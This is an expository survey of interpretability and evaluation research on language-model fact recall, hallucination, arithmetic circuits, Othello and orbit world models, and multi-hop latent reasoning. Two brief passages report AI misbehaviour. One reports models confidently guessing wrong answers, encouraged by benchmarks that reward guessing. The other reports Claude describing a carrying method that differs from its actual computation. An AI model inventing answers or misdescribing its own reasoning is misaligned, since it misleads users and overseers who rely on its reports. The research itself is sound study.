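In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) tested models on other things people do with facts they remember. They trained the models on synthetic biographies, then taught them a type of question using some of the people and tested them on the rest. The training data included everyone's biography, but it included these questions only for the first group.

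The models did well at simple recall but poorly at deciding whether someone was born in an even month, unless they first wrote the month down. They struggled even when they could name every person's birth month and had trained on 25,000 such questions, far more than it should take to sort twelve months into two groups. When comparing two people by an attribute with 100 possible ranks, models did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples. Comparison requires two facts at once, which also makes questions that chain one fact to another difficult. Some models could give a full birth date correctly but had trouble giving only the year, which comes last in an American date.

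Allen-Zhu and Li found that models had close to 0% accuracy at inverse search, which means identifying a person from their attributes, regardless of model size or training method, unless the training text gave the attributes before the name. GPT-4 had milder forms of the same problems. It gave the correct birth date for 99% of 4,779 celebrities from Wikipedia, but named only 42% of celebrities when given their birth date, birthplace and occupation. When asked whether a celebrity was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time if it had to answer without writing out steps, even though the question included the celebrity's birth year and city.

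Four-character Chinese idioms show the effect of order within a single phrase. GPT-4 filled in a missing last character 90.6% of the time, a missing third character 76.7%, a second 36.1% and a first 17.6%. The idioms are common enough that many Chinese school leavers can fill in whichever character is missing.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that these limits may be inherent in language models and hard to overcome by scaling. That is too strong if it includes models that write before answering, which can write down the month and then judge it. The inverse search results are less certain to apply to commercial models, because ordinary training text states many facts in both orders, which the controlled experiments deliberately avoided.

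### Facts that are missing and facts that are out of reach

You can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a model lacks a fact or can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel separated the two cases using only the models' answers. They tested each of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

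To find out whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continued the text or answered a question at that point, without any thinking. To find out whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. With g as the share of correct answers among eight attempts (leaving out the few that could not be graded), the definitions are:

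encoded: g > 0.5 in at least one of the two tasks with the original text
known: g > 0.5 in all four questions without it

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had encoded. For the least visited pages, it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those.

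The gap between encoding and knowing depends partly on how the two are defined. Suppose a model passes each test on a fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would count as having encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but as knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even if storage and access did not differ. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but the size of the gap still depends on the thresholds. The original text may also contain clues that let a model infer the answer.

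Two other results do not depend on those unequal thresholds. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and none of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they were multiple-choice. The reversal curse has evidently shrunk to a gap of several percentage points in current models, and the remaining gap looks like a failure to access facts the models have stored.

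In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested access in another way, by giving 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue, much as you might help someone remember a name by saying "Mary…". This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. Random or wrong first tokens made the models less accurate.

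The hint also narrows down the possible answers, so some of the corrected answers may be informed guesses. Sok and colleagues reply that the models could solve most of the corrected questions without the hint in at least some attempts with written reasoning. They add that the models continued a correct beginning more confidently than a wrong one of the same type that had seemed equally likely beforehand. The method isn't a practical remedy, because it requires the answer. Trying out possible first characters gained little because the models usually preferred their own wrong beginning.

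### What parameters, retrieval and thinking can fix

Adding parameters mainly helps a model store more facts. Calderon and colleagues classed 85% of facts as not encoded in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters, and 23% in the largest, which has 27 billion. The share of facts that a model had encoded but could not recall did not fall steadily with size, and it peaked at 40% when models answered without thinking. Sok and colleagues similarly found that larger models made fewer errors, but that supplying the first token corrected 40% to 50% of the errors at every size, except in the three weakest models. A frontier model that has already encoded nearly all of Wikipedia would therefore gain little on such facts from being larger. Greater size might still help with the many facts outside Wikipedia, which Calderon and colleagues did not test.

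Retrieval, in which software finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt, works for both missing and unreachable facts. It also avoids the reversal problem, because a search program can find a page from either name and the model can then read the fact in either direction. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend it for inverse search. Fine-tuning a model on new facts is a poor substitute. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, it quickly damaged facts already stored in the feed-forward layers.

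Thinking helps models recall facts they have encoded. With thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Written steps can help a model recall a fact even when the fact involves no steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this. One is that longer text allows more computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy in a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the gain came from the additional computation. On the first set, the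 benefit shrank when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The filler never did as well as real thinking, because the content of the thinking matters too. Real chains of thought tended to mention related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues removed any statement that revealed the answer and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking turned off, it regained most of the improvement in pass@k. Related facts apparently help the model recall an answer that it can't recall from the question alone. But the model produces these facts itself and sometimes invents them, and chains of thought that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

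Models also don't always think in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training that rewarded correct recall also helped. Thinking about every question would take a lot of computation, and Calderon and colleagues note that to avoid this, a model would have to recognise when direct recall is not enough.

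### Why models invent answers when recall fails

When a model cannot retrieve a fact, it often produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, rather than a reply such as "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

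They trace such answers first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not learned. But it does learn that a date follows "was born on", and if it imitates the text well, it will supply one. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their model had learned facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people it had never encountered.

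Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this must happen from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, s. Facts seen once indicate how many others the data missed altogether, just as many species seen only once suggest that a survey missed some. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose that 20% of the examples are birthdays seen only once, among 100 million examples in total. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model errs at least 18% of the time, less δ.

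This bound applies only to models that imitate text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. Developers could therefore train models after pretraining to stop inventing answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such grading, even a random guess at a birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, is better than saying "I don't know."

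Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects −0.2 and should not.

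Imagine two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory. On the other 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Their total scores depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
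| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in actual models comes from developers' pursuit of such scores. The remedy also requires some indication of when a model is likely to be wrong, and Sok and colleagues found one that is useful but far from dependable. In all 16 of their models, answers were more likely to be wrong when the probabilities at the first token of the answer were more widely spread. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, this measure ranks the wrong one as less certain about 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

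### How often current models invent answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

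A rate of 4% doesn't mean that 4% of their answers were false, and a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had the next lowest rate, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, answering 79% of questions correctly, and had the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is a little over half of the 21% it didn't get right. It gave no answer or a partly right one to the rest. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible might reasonably choose a different model from someone who cannot check the answers.

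The best scores have risen quickly. When the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score has since risen to 67, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Gemini's 4% shows that a model can learn to hold back most of its wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues predicted.

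## Whether arithmetic and game play rest on rules or on heuristics

Arithmetic and board games are good for comparing the heuristics account with the world-model account because researchers know the correct procedure and can look for it inside a model. A model that follows the procedure should handle numbers and positions unlike those it trained on, just as someone who knows column addition can add 48,213 and 7,969 without having seen those numbers together. If a model instead combines narrow rules, it should succeed only where enough of them apply and agree. For small numbers, it could also rely on memory, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100.

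### How a model gets 95 from 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, people who learned column addition at school add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1 and add it to 3 and 5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method, in which one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit.

Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a last digit of 5 means the sum is 95. The model doesn't need to carry anything, because the estimate is of the whole sum. But if the estimate were too low, at 84 to 93, the same last digit would give 85.

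When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums in a single pass. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. Anthropic's account is also incomplete, because its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

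### Neurons that follow narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already traced arithmetic to individual neurons in four models, including Llama-3-8B. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads and the feed-forward units affected the answer most. The heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward units built the answer from about layer 16 onwards. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

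About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for this. Most responded to a pattern that a person can recognise. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. A program sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these.

Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It did not collapse, partly because several rules support each answer. They also used only the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons it would need, and switched those off. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons associated with other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B,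 switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The second test is more convincing, because the researchers had to predict which neurons mattered for a particular problem. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. Somewhat unexpectedly for a bag of heuristics, the problems Llama-3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than the problems it got right. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so adding more heuristics would not necessarily have helped.

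### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described addition in much the same models as a general procedure. They looked at how the models represent whole numbers from 0 to 99 and found that a number's vector is approximately

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with the number a. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle and returns to its starting point after T steps, like a clock hand. C is a table of fitted weights that turns these nine values into a vector of the model's usual length. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and this version has four circles.

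To add two numbers on a circle, you add their angles and drop any full turns. For 36 + 59 this gives:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, ignoring hundreds |

If the vectors were perfectly precise, the circle with period 100 would be enough to identify a number's last two digits. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit there. The straight part of the helix separates 95 from 195, which have the same position on both circles.

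Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small models. GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward units in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum and then patched in the vector of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due to the helix formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing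 the helix from the vector also harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, which suggests that number vectors have further structure.

One step is missing. The angles could combine through the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the model performing this calculation. They know that the two helices go in and that a helix for the sum comes out.

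### One mechanism at two levels

The helix and the heuristic neurons are fairly compatible explanations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to GPT-J's important neurons varies periodically with the two numbers and their sum, with the same periods as the helix (2, 5, 10 and 100). When they replaced those inputs with values calculated from wave formulas, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and it also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, in clusters that each handle a narrow pattern, and these can also be described in both ways.

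The helix mostly describes the quantities that the model works with, and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. The remaining disagreement is whether the whole counts as an algorithm. The evidence fits a general method that the neurons carry out imperfectly. An exact Clock would add every pair of numbers correctly, but GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%, and both were less accurate with larger numbers. The helix of the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods at work.

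Transformers can add more precisely than Llama and GPT-J do. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers trained a small model only on addition and fully verified its procedure for adding multi-digit numbers. When they inserted it into a larger model and trained the larger model on addition and subtraction, that model reused the addition circuits for both. The imprecision in Llama and GPT-J therefore comes from what general training rewards, and perhaps from how they read numbers, rather than from a basic inability of transformers to add.

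### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of every disc, which a list of past moves does not directly show.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

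Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the model's vectors. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the numbers in a vector, was wrong on at least 20% of the squares. A probe built from a small neural network had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and about 26% on an untrained one. They also adjusted the model's vectors until this second probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so later layers were using the information.

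The linear probe had failed because it classified discs as black or white. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe could read the board, and simple changes to the vectors steered the predicted moves.

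In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found similar board features in all seven and matched these to the real board with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding evidently doesn't depend on one architecture.

A model can still compute the board accurately using many separate heuristics, and Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that the Othello model relies on such heuristics. The world-model and heuristics accounts may both be right about Othello, because the first concerns what the model represents and the second concerns how it computes that representation. The two accounts make different predictions when the model has to use the board for something new.

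### Testing what a model carries over to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model extrapolates when it has too few examples to determine an answer, which reveals its assumptions, or inductive bias. A model that represents Othello in terms of boards should extrapolate in those terms too.

They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 lists of moves with the labels of the resulting boards. They then looked at its predictions for other lists. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they calculated two scores. With f(x) for the predicted label of a list x, these are

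respecting the board = P[f(x) = f(y)], where x and y lead to the same board
distinguishing boards = 1 − P[f(x) = f(y)], where x and y lead to different boards

Both measures are needed, because a model that always answers 0 would do perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the measures so that a score of 0 means no information and a score of 1 is perfect.

Their Othello transformer, whose top predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time, scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had apparently given the model no tendency to rely on the state of the board. The model had learned to group boards by their legal moves, a sensible simplification when it was trained only to predict the next move. It distinguished boards less well when they allowed the same next moves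 (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63).

However, Vafa and colleagues also trained the models on natural questions about the board, and the earlier Othello training helped a great deal. When asked which colour had more discs, the transformer with that training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without it. Their other test, which used random labels on a hundred examples, was severe. Together, the results suggest that the model has usable information about the board but doesn't rely on that information alone.

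### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result from the same work concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple statistical method that received the true masses,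 positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

The researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to work out the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise a law that textbooks describe at length. All three models are more than a year old.

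Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure partly to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Neighbouring intervals began training with unrelated vectors, and the trained model represented space only roughly and could barely work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up when the model predicted many steps ahead.

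Their model still didn't learn forces accurately when given 100 past positions. A linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the model was given only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The model apparently fits a curve to a long history, as Kepler did, but calculates a force, as Newton did, when the history is short.

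These are correlations from probes, and the result for two positions is partly built in. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

so a model that predicts it accurately must compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The result for long histories is more informative. The models that saw more positions also made better predictions, so training for prediction gave them no reason to prefer forces. An ellipse is a perfectly good model of an orbit. It just doesn't answer questions about forces, and a test for Newton's law will count it as a failure.

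### Shortcuts through step-by-step procedures

Even an exact method inside a transformer need not resemble the textbook procedure. Many procedures work like an automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. In another of Vafa and colleagues' tests, a marker starts at position 1 on a line of up to five positions and moves right, moves left or stays put. Someone following a hundred moves would update the position a hundred times, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot take an extra step for every symbol it reads.

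It can use a shortcut. Since the sequences contain no moves off the end of the line, the final position is

1 + number of moves right − number of moves left

and attention can count over a whole sequence at once. This shortcut is exact, unlike a heuristic. Carrying has one too. In 2,481 + 1,519, the thousands column receives a carry because the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9 is the units column, where they add up to 10. A model could look up that column directly instead of passing the carry along from right to left.

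Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, uses the idea of shortcut automata to explain how transformers handle language. Klein argues that human language depends on structures such as trees, while the residual stream supports at most an ordered list, so transformers would produce similar language by different means. Klein draws examples from the first GPT model and has since archived the paper as an unsatisfactory draft, while standing by the general argument. Klein also points out that a picture of a road network contains the same information as a route-planning program's map, but nobody can run the program's operations on the picture. This distinction is useful for Othello, because finding the colour of all 64 squares in a model's vectors does not show that the model can do everything with them that a player does with a board.

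### Longer numbers and unfamiliar positions

If addition rests on heuristics, accuracy should fall as numbers get longer, because longer numbers require more rules and training text contains fewer examples of each. An exact procedure should stay accurate until the numbers exceed what the model's layers and numerical precision can handle. The older models look more like they use heuristics. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only numbers that fit into one token. A model that reads each digit separately, such as Gemma-2-9B, also needs a method for combining digits, which the helix does not supply.

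In games, a model that relies on heuristics should fail when familiar patterns combine in new ways, while one that tracks the whole board should perform almost as well as usual. Li and colleagues left a quarter of the games out of training, and their results favour whole-board tracking, though less strongly than it seems, because different openings can lead to the same position. The amount and variety of training data clearly mattered. When they trained the model on roughly 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, it made illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

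Strong play may require more than representing the current board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Leela is a specialised network that receives the board directly, so the finding shows that a transformer can learn this from chess but doesn't establish that language models learn it from text.

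Newer language models have improved at unfamiliar arithmetic, including the sums in unusual number bases that Queen and Zou tested. But they often write out their calculations or run code, and when they do, a correct answer is little evidence of what happens in one forward pass. When Han and Liu made newer open-weight models name the weekday of a date immediately, the best model was right only 84% of the time, although the same calendar rule covers every date.

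## Combining facts without writing down steps

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and radon has atomic number 86. A model that has stored both facts may still fail to answer "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps of recall, and they call the intermediate answer, 86, the bridge. A three-hop question adds another step, as in "What is the state flower of the nth state to join the US, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death?" To answer it, a model has to recall that Pushkin died at 37, that Nebraska was the 37th state, and that Nebraska's state flower is goldenrod.

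If a model can write down an intermediate result, such as "86", before it answers, it only has to recall one fact at a time. Researchers make it answer immediately to test whether it can also combine facts without writing down steps.

### Why the bridge has to appear early

A forward pass runs through the layers once, in a fixed order, and a model seems to store each fact mainly in the feed-forward units of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose layers around the 10th supply Tesla's age at death, 86, and layers around the 20th link 86 to radon. The model then has the 86 in time for the second look-up. If the facts are stored in the opposite order, it retrieves the 86 only after the layers that link it to radon have run.

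In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts a question needs would be in a usable order half of the time. If order were the only obstacle, a model that knew both facts should answer about half of all two-hop questions correctly, or more if it stores some facts in several places.

Models sometimes seem to find the intermediate fact, or bridge, in too late a layer to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises an experiment from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), in which Biran and colleagues took a vector from a late layer and inserted it into an earlier one, so that it went through the layers in between again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

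### Combining invented facts

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly from memory if its training text stated the answer. Balesni and colleagues ruled this out by inventing the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

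The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models that could be examined more closely, the right city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two fixes on Llama. They trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, which puts the facts in a usable order. Separately, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. Neither change helped, so layer order cannot fully explain the failure.

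Models did combine facts silently, at least some of the time, when both facts were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. The result for shared documents is ambiguous, because such a document also links Russ directly to Showing. In a third, more convincing experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a given person's favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine an invented fact with a real one, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. No text contained the combined answers, so the model must have combined the facts itself. If it had done so whenever it could recall both facts, it would have answered around 64% of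 the questions.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail because they learn the bridge in two different forms. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on a sentence about Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The vector that makes the model write "Hay" may not trigger the look-up of Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this because "Hay" then becomes an input token. This hypothesis doesn't explain why a single natural fact made such a difference, a question they left open.

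### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 symbols. All the facts appeared on their own in training, and 95% also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions correctly as long as the fact needed for the last step was one of the 95%. If that fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall the fact when asked directly.

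Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. For a direct question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers first have to identify Hay. This leaves the upper layers to retrieve the birthplace, which they were never trained to do for this fact. To check this explanation, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the last layer's vector from the one at layer 5. Its predictions were almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have more to do.

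This could also explain the results with Llama. Training text about real programming languages probably gave the model practice in using facts about Scala as a last step, whereas it had never used Hay's birthplace that way. If so, the model should fail at the reverse combination, with a natural fact first and an invented one last, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the network runs the same block twice. Whatever the block learns about a fact is then available in both rounds. The cosine similarity between the vector for the bridge at layer 5 and the vector for the same symbol as an input was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. On the kinds of question that the standard model had failed, looped versions of two model designs answered 54% to 97% correctly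 when the facts used invented symbols, and 62% to 79% when the facts were in ordinary English.

The remedy may not carry over to language models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that controlled studies usually train a network to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. When they trained networks on every token, both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training question. This test is harder than the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, where each symbol had twenty facts and nearly every bridge had therefore served as one in training. Zhang and Chen also built a network that passes the bridge to the second round as an input token. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on answers. With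 training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell. The network could still recall both facts but could no longer take the last step.

### How much scale helps

The largest models do better than these experiments suggest. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested several of them on questions like the one about Tesla, using facts with little connection to each other. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, all models were at or near chance.

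Accuracy looks more like it is limited by the number of steps than reduced steadily at each one. If every extra hop succeeded 60% of the time, 36% of three-hop answers would be right, which is close to the actual 34%. But 22% of four-hop answers would also be right, and fewer were. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions differ in other ways. Newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than the later Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right.

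Gemini's scores also come with some help. The prompts contained the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. (Its reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%.)

Brauer and colleagues studied such filler positions in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) add up to. Neither number is needed to find the other, so a model can look up both at once before adding them. With the logit lens, they could read one number at the early filler positions and the other at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek's answer was wrong, they could still read both numbers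 but not the sum.

The filler positions also affect the answer. In another task, Brauer and colleagues replaced the information DeepSeek had stored at these positions with information from a different question. The answer to that other question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Extra positions provide more room for intermediate results, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. That may be why filler raised Gemini's scores but didn't enable it to answer four-hop questions.

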